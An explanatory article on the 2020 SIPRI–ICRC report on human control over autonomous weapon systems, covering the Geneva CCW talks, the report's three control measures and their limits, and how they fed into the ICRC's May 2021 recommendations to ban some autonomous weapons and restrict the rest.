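# Moa Peldán Carlsson, the 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report on human control, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

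## The Geneva talks and the making of the 2020 report

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is a report by Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson on how people can keep control over weapons that find and strike targets without further instructions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control, published it in June 2020 jointly with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. By then, states had spent six years discussing such weapons in Geneva. They agreed that humans must stay responsible for the use of force, but not on what this requires of a commander or operator in practice. The report proposes three kinds of control measure: on the weapon's parameters of use, on the environment of use, and through human–machine interaction. These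 measures matter because a military lawyer can test a weapon against a specific limit, such as one on target types or hours of operation, much more easily than against a general demand for "human control".

### What the user does not know

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. SIPRI (2020) used nearly the same wording in the definition it published with the report. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence or sophistication, so fairly simple machines can meet it.

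In practice, an AWS differs from other weapons in what the user knows when activating it. (A user is anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with an AWS.) A soldier with a rifle, or a crew flying an armed drone by remote control, chooses a particular target and the time and place of the strike. The user of an AWS switches it on, and it applies force when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a set of technical indicators such as heat, shape or radar signature. Boulanin and colleagues describe the weapon as triggered by its environment, and the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

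Missile defence is the mildest example. A crew that puts such a system into automatic mode knows it will fire at incoming missiles, but not which ones, when, or where in the sky. Some loitering munitions are a harder case. These are flying bombs that circle over an area until they detect, for example, a radar's emissions, and then dive on the source. The people who launched one may not know which radar it will find, or who will be standing next to it by then.

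This gap in knowledge matters because international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, places its duties on people and ties many of those duties to particular attacks. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives, but never other civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

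Nobody in the Geneva talks disputes that these rules cover AWS, but they are hard for the user to apply because circumstances may change before the weapon fires. For example, a house is a lawful target while enemy troops are using it and stops being one when they leave.

### The convention and the consensus rule

States discuss AWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Løvold (2026) notes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that it is a framework convention with five protocols on specific weapons. Binding rules would therefore most naturally go in a further protocol. Stanciuc (2026) puts the number of countries in the talks at 128 in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

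The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every CCW state, observer states, and international and non-governmental organisations. Its original mandate was to explore and agree on possible recommendations. States deliberately kept this mandate broad because they still held very different views of the problem after three years of discussion.

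The GGE decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's account of the 2019 sessions for SIPRI's yearbook, reports that almost all states wanted the group to meet for 30 days over 2020 and 2021. Russia alone objected, citing the convention's poor finances, and proposed 20. States settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. The United States also used the consensus rule to change wording. Earlier GGE reports had contained the phrase "human control", but at US insistence the group removed it as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report, despite criticism from Brazil, Costa Rica and others. The rule has not changed since, and in November 2026 it allowed Russia, according to Løvold, to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate for further talks.

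### What the 2019 principles settled

In November 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, ten of which dated from 2018. The states confirmed that IHL applies fully to AWS and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must ensure accountability, including by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Other principles concern legal reviews of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and theft by terrorist groups, the protection of peaceful technology, and the need to avoid anthropomorphising the machines.

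The eleventh principle, listed as (c), was new. It provides that human–machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and that the "quality and extent" of that interaction should depend on factors including the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon. States agreed on no more than that, and the GGE concluded in 2019 that they still had to clarify what "type and degree" of interaction was necessary and what part control and judgement should play in it.

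The value of these principles is debatable. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by the British NGO Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, goes through the text paragraph by paragraph. It dismisses the statement that IHL applies as a straw man, since no state had argued the opposite. It considers principle (c) a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". That seems fair. Principle (c) links human involvement to legal compliance, but a state that lets an AWS roam for a week and a state that supervises it second by second could both claim to honour it.

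The principles also left open whether new law was necessary. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing IHL was enough, while many other states wanted a binding instrument. France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a compromise.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The idea that states should specify the human role, rather than the machine, predates the principles. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and explained its reasoning in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for a CCW meeting in April 2016. Moyes started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without any real awareness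 of what is going on, is not exercising substantive control. On these premises, human control is necessary and must be substantive. The word "meaningful" expresses that requirement without specifying how much control is enough.

The paper proposes four key elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it;
- reliable knowledge on the user's side of the intended result, of how the weapon works and of the setting in which it will operate;
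- a human decision to activate the weapon that rests on up-to-date information, with a chance to step in afterwards before it is too late;
- accountability to a certain standard, covering the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

The second element implies, roughly, that in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less predictability, and so less control. But a wide stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

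Moyes's main worry was legal. IHL requires judgements about each attack but does not precisely define how large an attack may be. If one activation of an AWS can cover many targets over a wide area and a long time, and states still call it a single attack, a commander may satisfy the rules with one broad judgement where the law used to demand several specific ones. Human judgement would then shrink without any change in the rules. This argument does not depend on how well the machines perform, so better software would not weaken it, as it would the claim that software cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

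The phrase also offered states a way to avoid a dispute over definitions. They had spent years trying to agree on which technology they were discussing. In 2019 India suggested the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru found that too restrictive. Russia had argued in 2018 for discussing future systems with advanced artificial intelligence instead of existing highly automated ones. At a late-night session in August 2019, its delegation frustrated others by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic. States had good reason to contest any technical definition, because it would also determine whose weapons fell under the rules. Starting from the human role postpones that dispute. States can first work out what a person must know and be able to do, and then consider whether a given weapon, used in a given way, allows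 it.

Delegations still disagreed about both the noun and the adjective in "meaningful human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", in line with a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Australia proposed a "system of control" that runs from design and training through to use. Article 36 had already told critics who called "meaningful" vague that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out the elements. Article 36 was right, but it was also conceding that the phrase decides nothing by itself.

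Boulanin and colleagues adopted Moyes's approach but dropped the adjective "meaningful". They chose "human control" as their framework because it had wide support in the GGE, would not go out of date as technology changed, and focused on the central concern, loss of control over the use of force. They differed from Moyes on one point. He had suggested reserving the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" for weapons that operate without the necessary human control, so that the label itself would mark them as unacceptable. The SIPRI–ICRC definition is neutral, so an AWS may be lawful or unlawful depending on the controls around it.

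### How the report came about

SIPRI and the ICRC had both followed the CCW talks from the outset. The ICRC wanted a list of concrete measures, and in a November 2019 statement to the CCW states it repeated its call for common understandings on the elements of human control. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the joint project.

The project's main event was an expert workshop in Stockholm on 17–18 June 2019, between the GGE's March and August sessions. The acknowledgements name 29 speakers and participants, including Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who was chairing the GGE that year, and Moyes of Article 36. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the experts fell into two broad schools. One held that better engineering could eventually overcome the legal difficulties, so a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. The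 other held that IHL requires people to make judgements whatever the machine can do, and therefore limits autonomy as such. In practice, both accepted the same three kinds of control measure as a minimum. This agreement is probably the workshop's most useful result, because a state can adopt the measures without first taking a side on the future of the technology. It is also fragile, because the first school may see less need for the measures as the weapons improve.

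Five peer reviewers commented on the draft. They knew the subject well, but the review was not independent. Three, Rain Liivoja, Merel Noorman and Patrick Stensson, had attended the workshop. A fourth, Kathleen Lawand, worked in the ICRC's legal division, and the fifth, Maya Brehm, had written for Article 36.

SIPRI announced the report as the first of its kind to outline specific control measures. Article 36 had published its key elements of human control four years earlier, so SIPRI's claim is true only if "measures" means limits concrete enough to write into a rule.

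In a disclaimer, the four authors take sole responsibility for the report's views, which are not official positions of SIPRI, the ICRC or the three governments that funded the work. The preface adds that these views do not necessarily reflect those of the workshop's participants. The disclaimer matters in the ICRC's case because governments give particular weight to its positions on IHL, and it did not issue its own formal recommendations on AWS until May 2021.

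### Peldán Carlsson's part

SIPRI's biography, *Moa Peldán Carlsson*, describes her as a former research assistant on emerging military and security technologies, with a degree in political science from Uppsala. Her SIPRI work on autonomous weapons dates from 2019 and 2020. She is the last of the four authors listed on the report's cover, but the order is alphabetical. SIPRI's press release quotes the other three and not her. SIPRI and the ICRC have not published who did what, so no idea in the report can be credited to her individually. The same caution applies to the yearbook account of the 2019 talks, which lists her first, with Boulanin as co-author.

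The clearest record of views under Peldán Carlsson's name alone is a set of slides on a different subject, nuclear deterrence, titled *Autonomous weapon systems and the impact on strategic stability* (2020). She presented them on 20 February 2020 at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro, at a seminar that Brazil had organised to help delegations prepare for that year's GGE. She defined strategic stability as a state in which countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

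She focused on entanglement, the growing connection between conventional and nuclear arms. She argued that autonomy drives entanglement by making it easier to put nuclear forces at risk with conventional weapons. A state that fears for its deterrent might then enlarge or modernise its arsenal, abandon a policy of no first use, raise its alert status, or even automate the decision to launch. A perceived threat can be enough to prompt such steps. She also listed stabilising effects, such as better preparation for crises, and cautioned that autonomy alone would not trigger escalation. Her closing advice was to agree on regulations and share information.

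The 2020 report is about a person using a weapon in a particular attack during an armed conflict, and about the civilians nearby. The Rio talk was about relations between nuclear-armed states, where an AWS can do damage before anyone fires it. FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* prints the written version under both her name and Boulanin's. In it, they accept that strategic stability lies outside the GGE's mandate. The one direct link they see between the subjects is that the group's work on human control could help to identify limits on the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control.

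## How the report turns human control into limits on a weapon

Boulanin and colleagues start from what the user does not know when activating the weapon. They examine how this gap in knowledge affects legal duties, moral responsibility and military effectiveness, then look for measures that narrow it or compensate for it.

### Three legal challenges and an ethical worry

They group the legal difficulties under three names: the numbers, context and predictability challenges.

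The numbers challenge arises because an AWS works with measurements, while IHL requires value judgements. Proportionality, for example, involves weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Software may estimate how many people are inside a building, but no calculation can determine how many deaths destroying a command post would justify. Many experts accept statistical tools as an aid to this judgement but not as a substitute.

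The context challenge is that a target's status or surroundings may change, for example when troops leave a house. Programmers fix the target profile in advance, so this can happen between programming and activation, or between activation and the strike.

Predictability matters because users must limit the effects of their weapons, and they can do so only if they can foresee those effects. In the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), Neil Davison distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A weapon that never malfunctions can still surprise its user, for instance by correctly detecting a truck of the programmed type that is carrying refugees. With machine learning, the user also may not know how the software reaches its output. The extreme case is a weapon that keeps learning after activation,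 which critics have called "unpredictable by design".

The ethical worry is that an AWS separates the decision to use force from its effect in time, space and understanding. Weeks may pass between the two. People who judge weapons by their results fear that this will bring unforeseen harm to civilians. Others care about the process and want a person to make each life-and-death decision and answer for the reasons. Their argument would hold even if an AWS harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do. An AWS also can't show mercy, as a soldier can by sparing an enemy whom the law permits them to kill, because it fires when the data match the target profile. Programmers could add an exception for white flags, but the AWS would still be following a fixed rule.

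Applied strictly, the process argument would rule out almost every autonomous weapon system except those that strike uninhabited military objects, such as incoming missiles. Boulanin and colleagues do not apply it that strictly. They look for measures that both reduce unpredictability and keep a person's intentions connected to the result.

### The two-part test

The authors condense all this into two requirements:

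- The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use. This takes an understanding of both the weapon and the environment.
- The user must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. This takes effective influence over how the weapon functions during it.

A commander fails the first requirement if they cannot foresee where the weapon will strike, however carefully they deliberate. An operator who knows exactly what the weapon will do still fails the second if they launch it only because of a prompt on a screen. The report attaches no probability to "reasonable certainty", so a commander applying the test knows what to assess but not how certain they must be.

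Both requirements apply to an attack, so it matters when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation. From that moment, any person or object that fits the target profile and is inside the weapon's area of operation is "directly endangered", even if the sensors have not found it yet. The phrase comes from a 1982 survey on the law of landmines. A rival view is that the attack begins only when the AWS detects or selects a target. One objection to this view is that a detection would count as an attack even if no strike followed. A more practical objection is that the main legal questions would apply at a moment when no person is deciding anything. If the attack starts at activation, the user's duty to call it off applies throughout the search.

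The issue remains open. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, find some support for the activation date in the CCW's protocol on mines, which treats placing a mine as using it. But they note that a user may activate some weapons far from the target area, where the weapons do not yet search for anything. They also cite a 2019 US working paper according to which activation might not be an attack.

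Treating an attack as starting when the weapon is activated does not limit the attack's size, which was Moyes's concern. An existing rule limits it somewhat by barring attackers from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. States have not settled whether that rule stops a user from assigning several such targets to an AWS in a single mission.

### The three control measures

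Designers and users can control a weapon's parameters of use by limiting the types of target, the breadth of the target profile, the area and duration of the search, and the number and kind of munitions. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Armed forces already rely on such limits, for example in active protection systems on tanks, which fire at incoming rockets and missiles. Davison cites a SIPRI survey that found 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition of an AWS. He says these generally attacked objects and mostly ran in autonomous mode for limited periods, and that the great majority could not move around.

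Parameter limits fail when lawful and unlawful targets look alike to a sensor. A warship is military by nature, so its radar signature is a good guide to its legal status. A pickup truck's status depends on who is using it and for what, so a more detailed profile will not help much. Planners can put schools and hospitals on a no-strike list, but the list is only as accurate as their last survey of the area.

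Controls on the environment of use keep civilians and the weapon apart. The user can choose a place without civilians or keep them out while the weapon is in use. Crews of air-defence systems use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away while the system is active. Armies have fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but these did not protect civilians, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In a town, the user can seldom exclude civilians. Judgement is still needed even in a well-enforced zone, because a soldier inside it may surrender or be wounded.

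Controls through human–machine interaction let the user watch the weapon, veto a strike or switch the weapon off. Specialists call this "human-on-the-loop" control. (With "human-in-the-loop" control, a person directs the selection of targets and the use of force, so the weapon is remote-controlled and not an autonomous weapon system.) Most loitering munitions have human-on-the-loop control, since their users are meant to monitor them through onboard sensors and a data link, or through separate surveillance. This control fails if the link drops, if the weapon acts faster than a person can think, or if a command takes too long to reach the weapon. The delay can range from milliseconds to minutes.

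### Choosing the mix

At the 2019 workshop, participants worked through fictional uses of AWS on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the right combination of measures depends on the weapon, the environment and the user, though most situations will need all three kinds of measure.

The main factors on the weapon's side are its targets, effects, mobility, sensors, complexity and length of operation. The environment may be more or less predictable, observable and controllable, and an adversary may interfere with it. Users differ in attention, training and how they divide the work. A weakness in one area calls for stricter limits in another. For example, a long search needs a narrower target profile, and a weapon that fires too fast for anyone to follow needs a more controlled environment. According to the report, weapons aimed at people are likely to need supervision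 or direct control in all circumstances, because a person's legal status can change in a moment. The report allows that supervision might be unnecessary for weapons aimed at objects in some narrow circumstances.

Many of these choices come long before any attack. Operators can switch off a weapon only if engineers gave it an off switch, and legal reviewers should check for such features before a state buys it. But human input at the design stage cannot replace control in use, because an engineer who writes a target profile for a truck cannot know who will be riding in one. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armed forces may therefore need to design and use autonomous systems so that they run at human speed. That would sacrifice some of the speed that makes these weapons attractive.

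Each of the workshop's two schools has its own reason to accept the three measures. Experts who expect technical fixes see them as making up for the limits of present sensors and software, while those who see permanent legal limits see them as a way for people to keep making the judgements that IHL assigns to them. Both schools expect the user to foresee whether an attack could have unlawful effects, and today that requires roughly the same restrictions under either view. If a weapon became predictable enough, the schools would disagree about the second half of the test, the user's judgement during the attack.

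### An illustration: a ship and a town

In an invented example, a warship at sea comes under missile attack, and its crew puts the defence system into automatic mode. The system targets fast objects on a collision course, which civilians do not normally operate. It stays on for a few minutes and covers only the airspace around the ship. The crew has warned other traffic away and can check the area by radar. Nobody can assess each missile in the seconds available, so supervision is weak, but the limits on the weapon and the control of its surroundings make up for much of that. The crew knows roughly what the system will do and has decided to use it at this time and place for this purpose. The system could still misclassify a friendly or civilian aircraft that strays into range.

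A munition might circle over a town for four hours, searching for military vehicles. Its target profile relies on shape and heat, and civilian lorries can look much the same. The user cannot clear the streets, and the traffic will change during the search. Because these two kinds of control are weak, the user depends on a video link and the power to veto a strike. If the enemy jams the link and the munition keeps searching, the user can neither foresee what it will hit nor influence it, so the attack fails both parts of the test.

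The user should have expected jamming, so it is no excuse. Boulanin and colleagues advise planners to assume that an adversary may cut the link and to compensate with tighter parameters. In this case, the munition could shut itself down on losing contact, or search only for something distinctively military, away from the town. Militaries may instead have an incentive to keep the weapon operating. *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)* discusses "last mile targeting", in which AI takes over for weapons that have lost contact with their operators. Boulanin and colleagues themselves list continued operation without a link among the advantages of AWS, but it also removes the user's last control over the weapon.

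### The weakness of human supervision

Supervision has the weakest evidence of the safeguards, though it may seem the most natural. Davison writes that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. Even then, he considers supervision "not a panacea", and research from aviation and air defence explains why.

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine. The more reliable a system seems, the less closely operators monitor it, especially if they have other tasks. Under-trust is the opposite problem, in which operators may ignore correct information or override the system without good reason after many false alarms or because the display is confusing. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 while using the Aegis combat system. Late re-engagement, or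 the "out-of-the-loop" problem, occurs when an idle operator cannot regain an understanding of the situation in time to deal with an emergency. A civilian example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after the autopilot suddenly disengaged and left the pilots in control.

The best-known military evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying them as enemy missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing “Fratricide”* (2005) names the three airmen who died. Two of the eleven US Patriot engagements in that phase of the war hit friendly aircraft. On paper, the system had a human safeguard. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as automated with a human override.

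Boulanin and colleagues attribute the incidents to the out-of-the-loop problem. They quote a commander who asked how to maintain vigilance through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation bias seems to have played a part too. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Michael Vane, then the army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews. The think tank CNAS (2017), which published a study of the Patriot by the army psychologist John Hawley, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. The incidents therefore don't point to a single psychological cause, but they show that a crew able to override a system can still let a false classification through.

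Training helps operators supervise an AWS. They need to know the weapon's limits, practise with unusual cases and keep practising. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system as a separate way for a controller to fail, alongside automation bias and poor awareness of the situation. Hawley calls an untrained operator "a warm body at the system's control station". People also supervise better when they take an active part, so Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it may be preferable to keep people in direct control of targeting where time allows, which would mean not using an AWS.

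More staff can help too. The authors cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study human–robot interaction, for the number of people needed to run a group of robotic vehicles safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads on them. The extra person is a safety officer. Two vehicles with one payload each need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people. The formula is a safety heuristic, not a legal threshold, so meeting it does not determine whether an attack is lawful. It does show how many people serious supervision could require. Twenty single-payload munitions would need 41 people, which would defeat much of the purpose of automating them.

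Better technology could make supervision worse. Operators may watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable, which would make them less likely to notice its remaining errors.

### When approval becomes a formality

Boulanin and colleagues point out that whether it is safer to have a person approve each strike than merely watch depends on what the approval involves. They treat a weapon as remote-controlled if the operator thinks about each target the machine proposes, but as an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled system if the operator only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation. This is persuasive, but it makes the definition of an AWS depend on an operator's state of mind, which outsiders can hardly inspect. The same equipment could also change category depending on how busy the operator is.

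Since 2020, rubber-stamping has become a larger issue because of AI decision-support systems, which process intelligence or recommend targets for people to approve. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems have received less attention than autonomous weapon systems, even as their role in targeting evolves. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two technologies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Both affect the human role in decisions to use force, but armed forces deploy them in different phases of the targeting cycle, according to SIPRI's summary of the comparison.

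That difference limits how far the 2020 report's measures can help. A cap on a weapon's flight time does not restrain a program that produces a list of buildings to bomb. Human–machine interaction is the measure that applies most easily to such a program, but it is also the least dependable.

The challenge about numbers also applies here. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, examines what AI support and its "quantification logics" mean for proportionality. She argues that attackers must exhaust their duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, an officer who formally approves a strike after only checking a computer's casualty estimate against a permitted maximum has skipped much of the legal work.

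### Whether the framework sets a minimum

Case-by-case balancing always allows a state that wants few limits to find that its circumstances call for few. Boulanin and colleagues name many variables but set no maximum duration or area, and they soften one minimum that the ICRC had proposed. In 2019 Davison called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. A year later he and his co-authors accepted that some weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision.

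It is possible to reject a uniform formula and still have a minimum. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose high human control as the default. They rank five levels:

1. A person selects the targets and initiates every attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
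3. A program selects targets and a person must approve each attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States may go down to level 3 or 4 only under internationally agreed exceptions written as specific rules. Level 4 might be acceptable for defensive systems such as the US Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which protect ships and other sites from incoming fire. Level 5 is never acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making count in favour of more control. The great advantage of this scheme is that a state would have to make its case and win agreement before relaxing control, instead of relying on its own balancing.

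Boulanin and colleagues partly answer this objection with a two-part test that applies to every attack. A user who is not reasonably certain of the effects, or cannot influence them, lacks sufficient control whatever the other factors. Boulanin and colleagues also think defining human control in technical detail is difficult and perhaps counterproductive. They would rather have states agree on limits for particular types of autonomous weapons, on the circumstances of use and on supervision. This is a sensible division of labour between researchers and governments, but it leaves states to set the minimum level of control, and they disagree about what it should be.

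In SIPRI's June 2021 study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac examined whether existing law already sets a standard for human control. They found that international humanitarian law gives no general answer on the type and degree of human–machine interaction it requires, but they identified three conditions for lawful use. Users must be able to foresee an autonomous weapon's effects, manage its operation within legal limits, and trace its effects back to the people responsible. The third condition makes accountability a more definite requirement than it was in the 2020 test, since investigators need records of who decided what.

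The amount of human involvement these conditions require depends on how states interpret IHL. If IHL regulates only effects, an armed force may combine people and machines however it likes, as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. If IHL also requires human evaluation and judgement, some human involvement is necessary however well the machine performs. For example, some states and experts infer from the duty to call off an unlawful attack that users must be able to supervise an AWS and intervene. Others reply that this reading could outlaw existing "fire-and-forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. In a 2021 study, Boulanin and colleagues therefore urge states to work through concrete cases, such as a swarm of anti-personnel AWS in a populated area, and to say which combinations of shared responsibility, automated judgement and distance they would find intolerable.

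## What the ICRC took into its May 2021 recommendations

In their 2021 SIPRI study, Boulanin and colleagues asked states to say which uses of AWS they would find intolerable. The ICRC (2021) had given its own answer a month earlier, on 12 May, when it asked states to ban AWS with unpredictable effects and AWS used against people, and to place binding limits on the rest. These limits closely resemble the control measures in the 2020 report, but the ICRC had raised most of them before that report came out.

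### The ICRC's papers from 2018 to 2020

The idea of banning autonomous weapons that target people goes back at least to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a round table with independent experts. The ICRC wrote that concerns about human agency, responsibility and dignity could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" such weapons. In November 2018 it submitted a working paper on human control to the CCW states, and its news release *Autonomous weapons* called for "strong, practical and future-proof limits". The ICRC did not choose a legal instrument, but argued that states needed a common understanding of the type and degree of human control whether they wanted a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct.

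In a March 2019 statement to the GGE, the ICRC (2019) set out much of its later position as questions. It asked whether a person must supervise the weapon throughout, how predictable the effects must be, how long and how widely the weapon may operate, and whether it may do so in populated areas. It added that public conscience might demand limits or prohibitions on AWS aimed at people. It also said that a standard of control could either require direct human control over all weapons, with exceptions for certain AWS, or permit AWS under meaningful human control and prohibit specific types. Its 2021 position takes the second approach.

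The Stockholm workshop took place three months later, and Davison's technical paper for the ICRC followed in August 2019. In July 2020, a month after the joint report with SIPRI, the ICRC submitted a commentary on the eleven guiding principles. It is one of 28 commentaries listed by Reaching Critical Will, which archives documents from disarmament talks. The ICRC later said the commentary proposed limits on how unpredictable an AWS may be, what it may target, how long and how widely it may operate, and where it may be used, along with a requirement for supervision. All five proposals reappear in the May 2021 position. The ICRC also later listed its statement at the GGE's September 2020 session among its sources, but didn't tie any particular recommendation to it.

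### What the 2020 report contributed

The ICRC published its position with a background paper, in which it attributes the recommendations to its own analyses, a series of published reports, and regular contact with states and experts. The 2020 report is the only one in the series named in the main text, and a footnote lists ten others, going back to 2014. Three more footnotes cite the 2020 report for the description of landmines as crude AWS, a list of states that had raised ethical concerns, and the view that these concerns are greater when AWS target people. The ICRC does not cite the report as the origin of any of the limits.

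Boulanin and colleagues, in turn, based most of their ethics section on the ICRC's 2018 paper. Davison had represented the ICRC on weapons issues for years, and Goussac worked there until 2020. Some of the resemblance between the report and the recommendations may therefore come from the same people working on both sides of the project. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the report added detail to proposals the ICRC was already developing.

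### Two prohibitions and four limits

The ICRC asked states to prohibit:

- AWS designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained";
- AWS designed or used to apply force against people.

For all other AWS, the ICRC proposed four kinds of limit and illustrated them with examples from existing military practice. It did not match these limits to the report's three measures, but they correspond roughly as follows.

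| Control measure in the 2020 report | ICRC limit in May 2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of use: target type and profile | Types of target, such as only objects that are military by nature | Split off and narrowed |
| Parameters of use: area, duration and weapon effects | Duration, geographical scope and scale of use | Split off, with the number of strikes added |
| Parameters of use: fail-safe mechanisms | No separate limit | Dropped, apart from the ability to deactivate the weapon |
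| Environment of use | Situations of use, such as only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Kept, with a stricter example |
| Human–machine interaction | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Kept, without the report's possible exception for some weapons aimed at objects |

An object is military "by nature" if it is military however it is being used. Examples are missiles, military radars and warships.

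The ICRC's recommendations leave less room for trade-offs than the 2020 report, in which a strong safeguard can often make up for a weak one. The ICRC also recommends a combination of measures, and it introduces its strictest examples with "such as", so states could settle for something looser. But if states adopted those examples as rules, many cases would no longer require weighing one safeguard against another. The rules would allow a warship to switch on its missile defence for a few minutes with other traffic warned away, but they would prohibit using a munition to search a town for military vehicles, however good its video link, because civilians are present.

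### From open options to binding rules

Boulanin and colleagues wanted their measures to inform "new rules, standards or best practices", without prejudging which. The ICRC also left this open until 2021, when it concluded that the limits should be legally binding, because existing IHL does not answer every question about AWS and a treaty would give states legal certainty. It also feared that, without a treaty, new military practices would erode the protection that civilians and soldiers now have. This could happen quickly, because many remote-controlled weapons can already find and select targets by themselves, and turning one into an AWS may take only a software upgrade or a new doctrine. The ICRC repeated the case for a treaty in its March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General.

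The ICRC thought political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could all complement a treaty. The ban on using autonomous weapons to target people needs a treaty more than the other prohibition does, because it would create a new rule. The ICRC believes that existing law already forbids the most unpredictable weapons, so a treaty would mainly clarify which ones those are.

### The ban on targeting people

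Boulanin and colleagues expected weapons aimed at people to need supervision or direct control, and said that extra constraints might be needed for ethical reasons. They listed excluding human targets as one possible measure but did not recommend a ban.

The ICRC's legal reason for going further is that a target profile cannot capture what protects a person from attack. That protection depends on conduct and intent, and it can change in seconds. The ICRC gives examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in December 2025 with an executive summary and editorial changes. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft, and a sensor cannot measure the motive. France and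 Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

The ICRC's ethical objection is that a weapon that kills on the basis of sensor data removes human agency from the decision, and with it the chance of restraint. The ICRC calls this "death by algorithm". It also saw a practical opportunity, because in 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines. Armed forces had "sentry guns" that could select human targets, but a person still had to authorise each use of force. States had already banned anti-personnel mines, which gave the ICRC a precedent for prohibiting weapons that their victims trigger.

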